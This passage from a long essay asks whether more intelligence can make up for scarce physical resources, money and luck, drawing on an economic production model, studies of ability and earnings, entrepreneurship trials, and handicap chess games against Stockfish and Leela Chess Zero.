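In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper, Kording and Marinescu (2025) applied this idea to the whole economy. They divided work into a physical sector and an intelligence sector, which contains everything that people or machines can do remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical because someone has to be there. "Intelligence" in this model means the amount of remote work as well as its quality, so adding computers increases it.

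If *P* is the output of the physical sector and *I* that of the intelligence sector, the output of the whole economy is

*Y* = (*wP*ʳ + (1 − *w*)*I*ʳ)¹ᐟʳ.

Here *w* is the weight of the physical sector, between 0 and 1, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − *r*). This is called a *production function with constant elasticity of substitution* because the elasticity doesn't depend on the amounts of the inputs.

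If the weights are equal and the elasticity is 0.5, then *r* is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2*PI*/(*P* + *I*). With physical capacity held at 1, raising intelligence from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to 20/11, or about 1.82. Raising intelligence to 100 raises output only to 200/101, or about 1.98, and no amount of intelligence will bring output to 2. When intelligence is at 10, another tenfold increase adds 0.16 to output, while doubling physical capacity instead would add 1.52.

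The ceiling exists because *r* is negative. As *I* grows, *I*ʳ shrinks towards zero, and only the physical term remains. When the elasticity is above 1, *r* is positive, so *I*ʳ grows without limit and so does output. When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes *P*ʷ × *I*¹⁻ʷ, which also has no ceiling.

| Elasticity | Output when intelligence is 10 | Output when intelligence is 100 | Ceiling |
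|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none |

Returns to intelligence diminish in every row, including those without a ceiling. At an elasticity of 1, for example, output is the square root of intelligence. The existence of a ceiling may matter little, since an economy with an elasticity of 0.9 has one but behaves much like an economy without one over the range in the table.

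### What the Brookings paper assumes and concludes

Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6 between physical and intelligence work as their main case, and also try values from 0.5 to about 0.9. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly, so they borrowed 0.6 from estimates of how easily US manufacturers can replace labour with capital, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour the intelligence input. The comparison is loose, because much factory labour is physical, and their own paper classifies manual jobs as physical.

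The weight of the physical sector is even less certain. They set it at 0.2, which gives a ceiling of about 11 when physical capacity is 1, compared with 2.83 under equal weights. With the weight still at 0.2, the ceiling is 5 if the elasticity is 0.5 and nearly 2 million if it is 0.9. The claim that returns to intelligence eventually run out is therefore compatible with almost any amount of growth before then.

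They also offer some indirect evidence. Computers and the internet added no more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth at their peak, although computing power was growing exponentially. Research productivity has fallen even as the number of researchers has risen. In a US survey from late 2024, AI tools saved users 5.4 per cent of their working time, or 1.4 per cent across all workers. None of these figures measures the elasticity. They are consistent with scarce physical inputs limiting what intelligence can achieve, but firms may also have been slow to reorganise around the new tools, the AI tools of 2024 may have been too weak, and the remaining research problems may be harder.

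The formula implies that output levels off if the elasticity is below 1 and physical capacity stays fixed, because more AI adds less and less. In the simulations, automation still raises output considerably before that point.

Wages are more complicated because workers can move between the sectors. As AI takes over intelligence tasks, physical workers become more productive because they have more and better intelligence to work with. But people who lose intelligence jobs move into physical work, where they share a fixed stock of machines and buildings, and this lowers wages. In the main simulation, which also holds the amount of AI fixed, wages rise and then fall as automation proceeds. Easier substitution raises output but lowers wages at this stage. With an elasticity of 0.5, wages are higher after full automation than before it began, but with 0.9 they are much lower.

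If the amount of AI doubles every six months during automation, wages rise quickly and then level off without falling. Kording and Marinescu also tried an elasticity of 1.33 with AI doubling every two years. In that case, wages fell before automation was complete but afterwards grew slowly without limit.

The rise and fall of wages in the main simulation is one possible outcome of the model, not a forecast. Kording and Marinescu chose the weight of 0.2, and another weight inside the physical sector, to illustrate that pattern. When they raised the first weight to 0.35, wages rose throughout.

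### Can intelligence replace what is scarce?

The most serious objection to the ceiling is that intelligence can change the elasticity. A video call replaces a flight, and a good enough simulation replaces some laboratory tests. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology may gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would make substitution easier over time. In the equal-weights example with intelligence at 100, increasing the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise output from 1.98 to 7.47 with no added physical capacity. Intelligence may also increase physical capacity, for example by designing cheaper machines. Doubling physical capacity would double the ceiling from 2 to 4.

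The reply is that these changes take time in the physical world. According to figures that Kording and Marinescu cite, the price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, halving roughly every 13 years. The price of getting an AI system to do a given task has recently halved about every six months. The US capital stock has grown by about 3.4 per cent a year. At that rate, physical capacity would increase by 18 per cent in five years, while an amount of AI that doubled every six months would grow about a thousandfold. In the equal-weights example with an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling would rise only from 2 to 2.36.

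Past rates may not last, since the people who achieved them had little help from AI. How far rates can rise depends partly on how many experiments better reasoning can make unnecessary. Good predictions can replace some trials without replacing all of them. For example, the AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which researchers otherwise have to work out through slow laboratory experiments. A designer with good predictions might need ten prototypes instead of a hundred, but would still have to build those ten. The political scientist Fukuyama praises AlphaFold in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, but the essay overstates the limits of prediction. It argues that new products have always needed a long process of trying, failing and modifying, and that no amount of intelligence will ever be enough to simulate how real objects behave.

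Other people's consent may be harder to replace. Fukuyama describes a presentation in which an engineer at a leading AI company suggested that advanced AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that engineers already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more for water, unionised workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners object to having the streets dug up. The finance minister has other priorities and cannot raise taxes. In many places armed gangs buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and threaten anyone who interferes.

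The example shows that better engineering would add little in such a city, because money and authority are scarcer. Fukuyama goes further, saying that a superintelligent machine could understand these problems but would have "no way of overcoming them". Yet he also says that "an implementation plan" is missing, and making a plan partly depends on reasoning. A good planner might find a route that disturbs fewer shops, offer the workers other jobs, or start in a district where residents already pay the gangs more than a new system would cost. She would still need a government willing to act on the plan and able to protect the people laying the pipes.

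Even when everyone agrees, the time that physical work takes limits how much better reasoning can speed up a project. Suppose a water system takes one year to design, two to negotiate and seven to build. A perfect designer who works instantly shortens the project from ten years to nine. If better planning also halves the negotiations and cuts construction by a fifth, the project takes 6.6 years. Most of that saving comes from the shorter negotiations and construction, but 5.6 years of digging and pipe-laying remain.

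## What studies of people show about ability, reasoning, money and luck

The formulas so far show how skill, money and repeated tries could make up for one another, but not how much each contributes to people's lives. Psychologists have measured intelligence far more often than reasoning quality, so most of the evidence about a threshold concerns intelligence.

### Do the returns to ability stop?

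The best-known evidence for a threshold comes from Swedish wages. Sweden used to test the cognitive ability of nearly all young men for military service. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the scores of 59,000 of these men with their later wages. Average scores rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The best-paid 1 per cent scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. Scores also levelled off, though less clearly, in the most prestigious occupations. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability.

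The sample is large but narrow. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) quotes the paper's description of it. Of 670,203 men who entered the labour market in the period, the researchers kept 59,387. All were born in Sweden, and the researchers had their test scores and could follow their working lives for eleven years around the age of 40. The top 1 per cent is therefore only about 590 men. The study leaves out women, immigrants and income other than wages.

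Similar records from Finland show no plateau. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, compared men's test scores with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45, using complete records for up to 336,000 men. Average scores hardly changed across the bottom 40 per cent of earners, then rose more and more steeply. Men in the top 1 per cent of earners scored on average at the 80th percentile of the test, 12 percentiles higher than men at the 90th percentile of earnings, who scored about 8 percentiles higher than men at the 80th.

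Terviö later joined Bratsberg and Rogeberg to compare more than 350,000 men in Finland with a similar number in Norway. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes their results. In both countries, the top 1 per cent of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1 per cent. Some men with high scores earned very little, but hardly any with the lowest scores were among the top earners.

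Terviö could not explain why Sweden differed. One of his suggestions was that business owners there might take more of their income as dividends or capital gains, which wage records miss. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, give this some support. Among Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975, a given rise in test scores went with a percentage rise in capital income nearly three times as large as the one in labour earnings. Much of this difference remained when they compared brothers. A plateau in wages could therefore hide continuing gains in capital income, though their study doesn't show that this happens among top earners. Two other countries showed no plateau, so it is hard to treat the Swedish result as a general law.

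In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested whether greater ability stops helping, or becomes harmful, above some level. They used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain to compare ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. Most outcomes either improved steadily with ability or had almost no relation to it. The researchers found no level above which more ability stopped helping, and no sign that it did harm. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained, on average, only an extra 0.1 per cent of the variation between people.

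That small figure is weaker evidence against a threshold than it looks. Suppose an outcome rises by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability up to an IQ of 120 and then stops rising. Only about 9 per cent of people score above 120, so a simple curve would explain only about 0.1 per cent more of the variation than a straight line. It matters more whether the same bend recurs across studies, and Brown and colleagues found that many of the bends they detected did not. But samples of the general population include few people at the very top, so they are poorly suited to finding a change there.

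### Differences within the top 1 per cent

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in the United States in 1971, focuses on people of very high ability. Its researchers gave children of about 12 or 13 the SAT, a college entrance test meant for people several years older. Many of them would have got nearly full marks on a test for their own age, which would have hidden the differences between them. Those differences can be large, because the top 1 per cent covers more than a third of the whole range of ability, according to *A Century of Findings on Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski, 2016).

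Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report on more than 2,300 people who had scored in the top 1 per cent of their age group as children, over 25 years after they took the test. Among those in the top quarter of this group, 13.2 per cent had obtained a patent, compared with 4.8 per cent in the bottom quarter and about 1 per cent of the US population. In the top quarter, 10.5 per cent had an income in the top 5 per cent of the country, compared with 4.8 per cent in the bottom quarter. The bottom quarter were therefore no more likely than other Americans to have an income that high, despite their high scores as children.

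Better education does not fully explain these differences. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) followed 1,586 of the participants and compared people whose highest degree was at the same level. At each level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), those with higher childhood mathematics scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

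The main weakness is that these children were not a random sample of the most able. They came through talent searches, which probably attracted ambitious families, and Stanley personally helped many of them. Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016) provide a useful check because they followed 259 people from a separate programme at Duke University, whose childhood scores put them in about the top 1 in 10,000. By the age of 40, 37 per cent had doctorates and 9 per cent had patents. Among Stanley's participants at the same level, the figures were 44 and 15 per cent. Stanley's help may have made some difference, but the Duke group also did very well without it.

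### How the results fit together

The Swedish researchers asked how able people are at each level of pay, while Lubinski and Benbow asked how much people achieve at each level of ability. These questions can have different answers even in the same population.

Suppose 1,000 of a country's 10,000 workers are very able. One in five of the very able workers gets a job that pays £100,000 a year, as does one in twenty of the others. Everyone else earns £30,000. One person in 1,000, whatever their ability, also inherits a business that pays £1 million a year.

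| Income | Very able people | Other people | Share who are very able |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | about 800 | about 8,550 | 9% |
| £100,000 | about 200 | about 450 | 31% |
| £1 million | 1 | 9 | 10% |

The very able earn about £10,500 a year more than other people on average, and being able never lowers anyone's chance of a high income. The share in the last column still falls at the top because the largest incomes come from inheritance, and most heirs, like most people, are not exceptionally able.

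This is *selection among the successful*. When researchers choose people by their success, they also choose them for whatever else produced it. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains how Denrell and Liu (2012) showed that luck can have the same effect without any inheritance. In one of their models, each success makes the next more likely, as when a first good job leads to a better one. This helps highly skilled people little because they already succeed most of the time, but it can make moderately skilled people much more successful. Since moderately skilled people are much more common, they come to outnumber the highly skilled at the very top. But when Denrell and Liu made the effect of luck weak, the best performers were also the most skilled, which is closer to the Finnish and Norwegian pattern.

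Test ceilings explain another part of the disagreement. The Swedish army reported ability on a nine-point scale, and about 15 per cent of the men in the sample scored 8 or 9. Nearly everyone in Stanley's study would probably have scored 9, so the Swedish data can't show whether differences within the top 1 per cent matter. But the ceiling does not explain the plateau, because the average score on the plateau was only about 7.4 out of 9. The Finnish army also used a nine-point scale, and Terviö found the same rising curve with that scale as with more detailed scores.

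Findings also depend on which outcome a study measures. High pay can come from managing people, owning a business or choosing a lucrative profession, while a patent requires solving a technical problem that nobody has solved. Terviö cites a study of Finnish inventors by Aghion and colleagues in which about 7 per cent of men with the highest score in spatial reasoning had filed patents, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median.

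Some outcomes do not measure success clearly. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, compared the test scores of 5,858 British people at age 10 with their finances at about 46. More able people generally had healthier finances, but those with low scores and those with high scores both owed less than those in the middle. Gladstone and Barrett suggest that the least able may have trouble getting credit and the most able may not need it. If so, low debt means different things for the two groups. The results also leave out many people who took the tests as children, some of whom had dropped out of the study.

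These studies give little support to a general threshold in ability, but they do show that ability predicts many outcomes only weakly. In the data that Gladstone and Barrett used, childhood ability correlated at 0.13 with savings and 0.21 with household income, so it accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in either.

### A simulation of talent and luck

Some people have used a computer simulation from *Talent versus Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) to argue that luck matters more than talent. The simulation has 1,000 imaginary people, each with a fixed talent between 0 and 1, drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Everyone starts with 10 units of capital and stays in one place on a map for a 40-year working life, divided into six-month steps. Lucky and unlucky events drift across the map at random.

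At each step, one of three things happens to a person:

- If no event reaches her, her capital stays the same.
- If an unlucky event reaches her, her capital halves, however talented she is.
- If a lucky event reaches her, her capital doubles with a probability equal to her talent. Otherwise it stays the same.

In the simulation run that Pluchino and colleagues describe in most detail, the richest person had almost exactly average talent (0.61) and ended with 2,560 units of capital after eight more doublings than halvings. The most talented person (0.89) ended with only 0.625 units. A few people held most of the capital although talent varied little, and this inequality resembles the distribution of wealth in real countries.

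A simpler version shows how far this follows from the rules. Suppose each person meets on average five lucky and five unlucky events, scattered at random. Someone with a talent of 0.7 can expect half a doubling more over her life than someone with a talent of 0.6, which multiplies her typical final capital by about 1.4. But luck affects how many events of each kind she meets and whether she profits from the good ones. It typically shifts her result by about 2.8 doublings, which multiplies or divides her capital by about 7. Measured in doublings, talent accounts for only 3 per cent of the differences between people.

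The table shows how this share changes with two of the assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of differences due to talent |
|---|---|
| Five lucky and five unlucky events each | 3% |
| The same, but talent also helps people avoid losses | 17% |
| Fifty lucky and fifty unlucky events each | 24% |
| Fifty of each, and talent also helps people avoid losses | 67% |

In the second and fourth rows, a person escapes an unlucky event with a probability equal to her talent. This seems at least as reasonable as the original rule, since a capable shopkeeper can insure her stock or move away from a failing street. Talent matters more when people face more events, because good and bad luck partly average out if the events are independent. Pluchino and colleagues chose rules under which luck would matter a great deal, so their simulation can't show how much it matters in reality.

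In the five-event version, the richest of 1,000 people would have a talent of about 0.67 on average. That is higher than about three-quarters of the population but far below the highest talent, which would be about 0.92. Although the richest person is seldom the most talented, talent still raises expected capital considerably. A person with a talent of 0.7 can expect 65 per cent more capital on average than one with a talent of 0.6.

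### Why the richest are a bad test

The same reasoning applies to rationality, but people can also choose how much to leave to luck. Those who choose badly may be the only ones with any chance of reaching the very top.

Suppose 10,000 people have £100,000 each. Of these, 9,000 invest sensibly and end with between £150,000 and £400,000, or £250,000 on average. The other 1,000 each put everything into a venture that has a 1 per cent chance of paying £10 million and otherwise loses all their money. About ten of them will end with £10 million and about 990 with nothing, an average of £100,000. The richest people in the whole group will therefore be gamblers. A journalist who interviewed only them would hear that success comes from risking everything, and would miss the 990 or so who did the same and lost.

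Commenters on LessWrong made the same point in 2009 with their imaginary lottery world. To find out whether good reasoning helps on average, a researcher has to start with everyone who made a choice, including those who failed. Stanley's study did something similar for ability by choosing people by their childhood scores and then recording what they later achieved.

We can be less sure how well the argument describes people who are actually rich. If bad gambles were the usual route to the top, the most successful people should be no better than average at reasoning, and perhaps worse. The tests of Finnish and Norwegian men measured intelligence rather than reasoning quality, but they showed no sign that scores fall among the top 1 per cent of earners. However, that group is largely people with well-paid work, and gamblers may be far more common among the richest one in a million. A long shot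 can also be rational. Someone with a small fortune to spare may sensibly stake part of it on a venture that will probably fail, and a founder who would be unhappy with less than £10 million has no reason to choose the safe investment.

### Reasoning apart from intelligence

Unlike these studies, *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2007) tested whether people reason well with the intelligence they have. The researchers gave seven kinds of decision task to 360 adults from varied backgrounds in the Pittsburgh area. One tested whether people changed their minds when a choice was described in terms of losses instead of gains. Others tested whether they kept spending on a failing plan because they had already paid for it, whether their confidence matched how often they were right, and whether their estimates of different risks were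 consistent with one another.

The participants also said which of 41 bad outcomes they had experienced, from throwing away spoiled food to going bankrupt. The researchers gave more weight to rarer outcomes and allowed for whether each person could have experienced them. For example, only someone who has had a driving licence can lose one.

People who did better on the decision tasks reported fewer bad outcomes, with a correlation of roughly 0.3. This is well above Alexander's guess of 0.1, but his guess was about formal training and worldly success, while this study measured existing competence and the harm people had avoided. A relationship remained after the researchers took account of age, education, social background and scores on two tests of cognitive ability, as one would expect if reasoning quality has its own effect on people's lives.

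The evidence is weaker than it sounds, partly because tests measure intelligence imperfectly. Suppose that only true intelligence affects how many bad outcomes people have, with a correlation of −0.35, and that true intelligence has a correlation of 0.7 with the decision tasks and 0.8 with the intelligence tests. After the researchers control for the intelligence tests, the decision tasks will still have a correlation of about −0.11 with bad outcomes, because they pick up some of the intelligence that those tests missed. Bad outcomes may also lower people's scores on the decision tasks. For example, a person who has just gone bankrupt may be too worried to concentrate on a long set of questions. The researchers also relied on people to remember and admit their own misfortunes.

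Even if the correlation were entirely causal, it would not show that a course in decision-making helps. Being tall helps in basketball, but no course makes anyone taller. To find out what a change in reasoning or resources does, researchers need to change one of them for randomly chosen people and not for the rest.

### What happens when founders get money

The largest such test of money involved YouWiN!, a Nigerian business plan competition. World Bank economist McKenzie (2017) studied it in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*. Almost 24,000 people applied. The organisers gave grants to the applicants with the highest scores, then chose 729 more winners at random from 1,841 semi-finalists. The grants averaged almost $50,000, a large sum for a small Nigerian business.

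Three years after applying, winners of the grant draw who had wanted to start a business were 37 percentage points more likely to be running one than those who lost. Among people who already had a business, winners were 20 points more likely to still be running it. In both groups, winning raised the chance of having a firm with ten or more workers by more than 20 points. Sales and profits also rose. McKenzie concluded that the grants worked mainly by letting owners buy equipment and hire people.

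Because the winners were drawn at random, differences in talent cannot explain these results. But the draw included only semi-finalists, who had already written convincing plans, so a typical Nigerian might have gained less from $50,000. Some of the winners' new customers may have come from rival firms, in which case the country gained less than the winners did.

The grants were expensive. If winning raised the chance of having a firm with at least ten workers by 22 percentage points, each additional firm of that size cost nearly $230,000 (about $50,000 / 0.22). McKenzie estimated that each additional job cost about $8,500.

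Such grants could achieve more if better judgement helped funders choose the people who would use them best. *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success Is Hard* (McKenzie and Sansone, 2019) compared three ways of predicting which firms would succeed: the judges' scores for the business plans, simple statistical models, and machine learning, which searches large amounts of data for patterns. The judges' scores did not correlate with firms' survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. A few facts about the founders, such as their age, gender, ability and line of business, had some predictive value. Machine learning did not noticeably improve on the simple models, and every method predicted poorly.

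This resembles the finding that rules of thumb and more powerful statistical methods were about equally accurate when they used the same clues. Most of what decided a firm's success was probably missing from the application. The judges may have been somewhat better than they appear, though, because the firms in the comparison had already passed earlier rounds. If scores had a correlation of 0.3 with success among all applicants, the correlation among the top-scoring tenth would be only about 0.13. Judges can be useful for rejecting hopeless plans even if they can't rank the good ones.

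### What happens when founders learn to test their ideas

Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020) tried to improve founders' reasoning. In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, they randomly divided 116 new Italian firms into two groups. Both attended ten training sessions on how to get feedback from customers and judge whether an idea could work. The researchers also taught one group to work as scientists do, by explaining why an idea should succeed, drawing predictions from the explanation and testing them rigorously. The other group followed its own intuition about how to use the feedback.

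Suppose Ruth believes commuters will buy breakfast from a shop on Mill Street. With ordinary training, she might ask some of them whether they like the idea, and be encouraged when they say yes. With the scientific training, she would first decide to give up the idea unless at least 30 of every 200 commuters buy something, and then run a stall for a week. Polite answers then can't mislead her, and she can't lower the standard after seeing the result.

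Over about a year, the scientifically trained founders earned more revenue and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but no more likely to give up altogether. Both groups had the same number of sessions, so extra attention from instructors probably doesn't explain these differences. The main weakness is the small sample. A trial with 58 firms in each group, each measured once, would reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more. The researchers measured the firms repeatedly, which helped somewhat, but most young firms earn little or nothing, so a few successful ones can greatly change average revenue.

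*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making: Large-Scale Replication and Extension* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) later combined four trials covering 759 firms in total, enough to detect effects of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Trained founders were more likely than others to abandon their ideas, which the first trial had not found. They also tended to change direction a few times, while other founders more often did so many times or not at all.

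Giving up can count as a success, depending on what the founder would otherwise have done. If Ruth's breakfast shop would have lost £30,000, a week at the stall that persuades her not to open it is worth nearly £30,000 to her, although her revenue is zero. A researcher who counts surviving firms would record her as a failure. McKenzie counted survival as a benefit in Nigeria, so if the training led a founder to make the same decision, it could look harmful by that measure even though it saved the founder money.

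### Can the trials be compared?

The Nigerian grants had larger and clearer effects than the Italian training, but a $50,000 grant is also a far larger intervention than ten training sessions, so the difference does not show that money matters more than reasoning. A fair comparison would measure what each achieves for the same cost.

Suppose a course in testing ideas costs $1,000 per founder, so that one grant would pay for 50 places. If the grant raises a founder's chance of having a firm with ten or more workers by 22 percentage points, the course needs to raise it by only 0.44 points to be equally good value. If about 10 per cent of founders reach that size without the course, a trial would need more than 70,000 founders in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a small effect, far more than ordinary trials have. Cheap improvements in reasoning can therefore be as good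 value as large grants even when ordinary trials find no effect.

The same calculation gives no reason to assume that such courses work, because a course with no effect would produce the same result in a trial with a few hundred founders. The cost per founder also includes the value of the time spent on training and tests, which may be the largest part for someone running a business alone.

The trials also took place under very different conditions. A small firm in Nigeria may be unable to borrow at a reasonable rate, so a grant provides what it lacks most. An Italian founder with a laptop and an untested idea may need little money at first, and her greatest risk may be spending two years on a product that nobody wants. If the trials had swapped countries, the training and the grants might both have helped less.

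Neither the Nigerian trial nor the Italian trials varied both money and reasoning. The Nigerian semi-finalists had all been offered a four-day course in business planning before the draw, so McKenzie's results show what money adds for people who already have some training. The Italian trials show what better reasoning adds for people who receive no extra money. These trials therefore can't show whether good reasoning makes money more useful, as it does for a gambler who knows how much to stake, or whether either can replace the other.

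A single trial could answer this if researchers divided similar founders into four groups and gave them money, training, both or neither. Suppose that after three years 20 per cent of the founders given neither had a profitable firm, as did 24 per cent of those given training alone, 40 per cent of those given money alone and 52 per cent of those given both. Training would add 4 percentage points without the money and 12 with it. If the researchers also varied the size of the grant, they could estimate how much money would help as much as the training, for those founders and that goal.

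## Chess handicaps as a measure of skill against material

Chess players have long played handicap games, which resemble a trial that varies both skill and resources. The stronger player gives *odds* by starting without a knight, a rook or even the queen. An organiser can set the gap in skill by choosing the players and the gap in resources by choosing which pieces to remove. The goal and the rules stay the same.

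### The price of a piece

The Elo formula gives a player rated *D* points above her opponent an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10⁻ᴰᐟ⁴⁰⁰),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. According to *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, a lead of 400 points should make a player ten times as likely to win, which gives her an expected score of about 91 per cent. Club players are often rated between 1000 and 2000, and grandmasters usually above 2500.

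In *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, Pav (2025) measured the value of pieces in rating points. He took a random position from each of about three million games that people played on the website Lichess, and estimated how ratings and pieces together predicted the winner. Being a knight ahead was worth about 195 rating points, a rook 311 and a queen 650. By these figures, a player who is a rook ahead should score about 86 per cent against an equally rated opponent, and 50 per cent against someone rated 311 points higher.

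The weakness of this method is that players usually win pieces by playing well. A player who is a rook ahead by move 30 may be playing better that day than her rating suggests. In a handicap match, the rook is removed before the first move, so the advantage can't be a result of either player's form.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played handicap games against Stockfish 14, a free chess program. His rating was about 1100, and Stockfish's was an estimated 3549. By the Elo formula, he had about one chance in 1.3 million of winning a game on equal terms.

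| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results | Rating needed to do as well on equal terms |
|---|---|---|
| Rook | One win in about 50 games | about 2870 |
| Two bishops | Two wins in four games | about 3550 |
| Queen | Nine wins in ten games | about 3930 |

He also tried a few games in which Stockfish lacked only a knight, and lost them all.

He tried to avoid bad blunders and to exchange pieces whenever he could. By the usual count (a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9), he started with 39 points and Stockfish, playing without its queen, started with 30. If both sides lost all their knights and bishops, he would have 27 points against 18, so his advantage would grow from 30 to 50 per cent. The position would also be simpler, with fewer ways for Stockfish to trick him.

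Stockfish's missing rook helped titotal much less than its two missing bishops, although the usual count puts them only one point apart. Resources give an agent little protection until it can use them, and a rook, which starts in the corner, often can't do much until other pieces have left the board. In the opening, titotal was therefore facing almost the full force of Stockfish, and he had usually lost most of his advantage by the time he could use his extra rook.

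He concluded that there is always some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome, and that this would also apply in a conflict with an AI. He added that his games showed very little about how large that imbalance would need to be.

titotal's results are surprising even as a measurement of chess. If a queen were worth only the 650 Elo points that Pav found, he would still have been about 1800 points short, with around a one in 30,000 chance of winning. The Elo formula is unreliable for such large gaps, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best replies, which works well from an equal position. When Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses against perfect play, and this method doesn't particularly favor the one that an amateur would find hardest to answer.

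### Engines that expect mistakes

Suppose an engine that is a knight down has two possible moves. The safe move gives it a 10 per cent chance of winning. The other move sets a trap, and gives it a 5 per cent chance if the opponent sees the trap or a 60 per cent chance if he misses it. The safe move is better against a perfect opponent. But if the opponent misses such traps 30 per cent of the time, setting the trap gives the engine a 21.5 per cent chance (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 60), more than twice its chance with the safe move. The trap is the better choice against anyone who would miss it more than about 9 per cent of the time.

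The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, a free engine built around a neural network, have made versions that play this way. They began with a setting called *contempt*, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. This helped, but the network had learned from ordinary games and often misjudged positions with several pieces missing. Without its bishops, the network seemed to evaluate positions as though the bishops were still there, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024).

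Developers then trained networks specially for handicaps. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they used games in which the earlier version played without one of its knights against an engine that imitated strong human players. With the same handicap, the resulting network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14 games, drawing two and losing two. Komodo Dragon, a conventional engine, had won only three of 21 knight-handicap games against grandmasters, drawing eight and losing ten. The Lenderman match was unofficial and took place online, so the comparison isn't exact.

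Even with the specially trained networks, more calculation could make a handicapped engine worse. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that Leela's results improved as it examined more positions, but only up to a point. Beyond that, it began to play like the best engines in ordinary chess, which are weaker when they give odds. A deeper search finds the correct reply to every trap, so an engine that assumes its opponent will also find that reply stops setting traps. A new search method that corrected for this added about 150 rating points against people online. Better reasoning from a false assumption about the opponent had produced worse results, and correcting the assumption helped more than further calculation.

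Better modelling of the opponent may not explain all of the improvement. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the handicap engines on his home computers and tunes their settings, points out that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges whoever the opponent is. As Kaufman (2025) puts it in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. The same principle underlies titotal's strategy for the player who is ahead. But Kaufman also reports that the special versions are far better than normal engines at giving odds to programs trained on human games, and he thinks the difference is probably smaller against traditional engines. This would be expected if part of the special versions' skill lies in exploiting human mistakes.

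These developments undermine titotal's measurements. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, even an early version that relied on contempt alone performed at about 1800 in rapid games on Lichess when playing without its queen. titotal was rated 1600 in such games, so that version should have scored about 76 per cent against him, whereas Stockfish scored 10 per cent with the same handicap. The 76 per cent is a prediction from ratings rather than a match result, but the gap is very large. By December 2025, a person needed to be nearly as strong as an international master (about 2400) to score 50 per cent against the latest version in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes.

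His general conclusion still holds, because a large enough handicap will defeat any engine; one left with only a king cannot win, however well it plays. But his estimate of how much material makes up for a lack of skill depended on an engine that wasn't designed for the task.

### Grandmasters with an extra rook

The strictest test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 31 games in which Leela started without a rook against players with an average rating of 2166. The players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and they earned prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once on one computer. It won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, which corresponds to a rating of 2321.

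People had to play extremely well to beat Leela. Lichess scores each player's accuracy by comparing their moves with Stockfish's choices. Nobody who scored below 97 per cent won, and some players lost with scores of 90 to 92 per cent. Leela typically recovered gradually until its opponent made one serious mistake that brought the game close, then won through the opponent's further small errors.

In blitz, the same handicap was too small even for some of the best players in the world. Playing without a rook against grandmasters in the world's top 50, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost nine, a performance rating of about 2909. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players, lost 14 to 2 when Leela lacked a knight and 9.5 to 4.5 when it lacked a rook. By the Elo formula, his result with the larger handicap was about 200 points better, a smaller improvement than he had expected. But the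 two matches totaled only 30 games, and Kaufman had moved Leela to a faster computer before the second.

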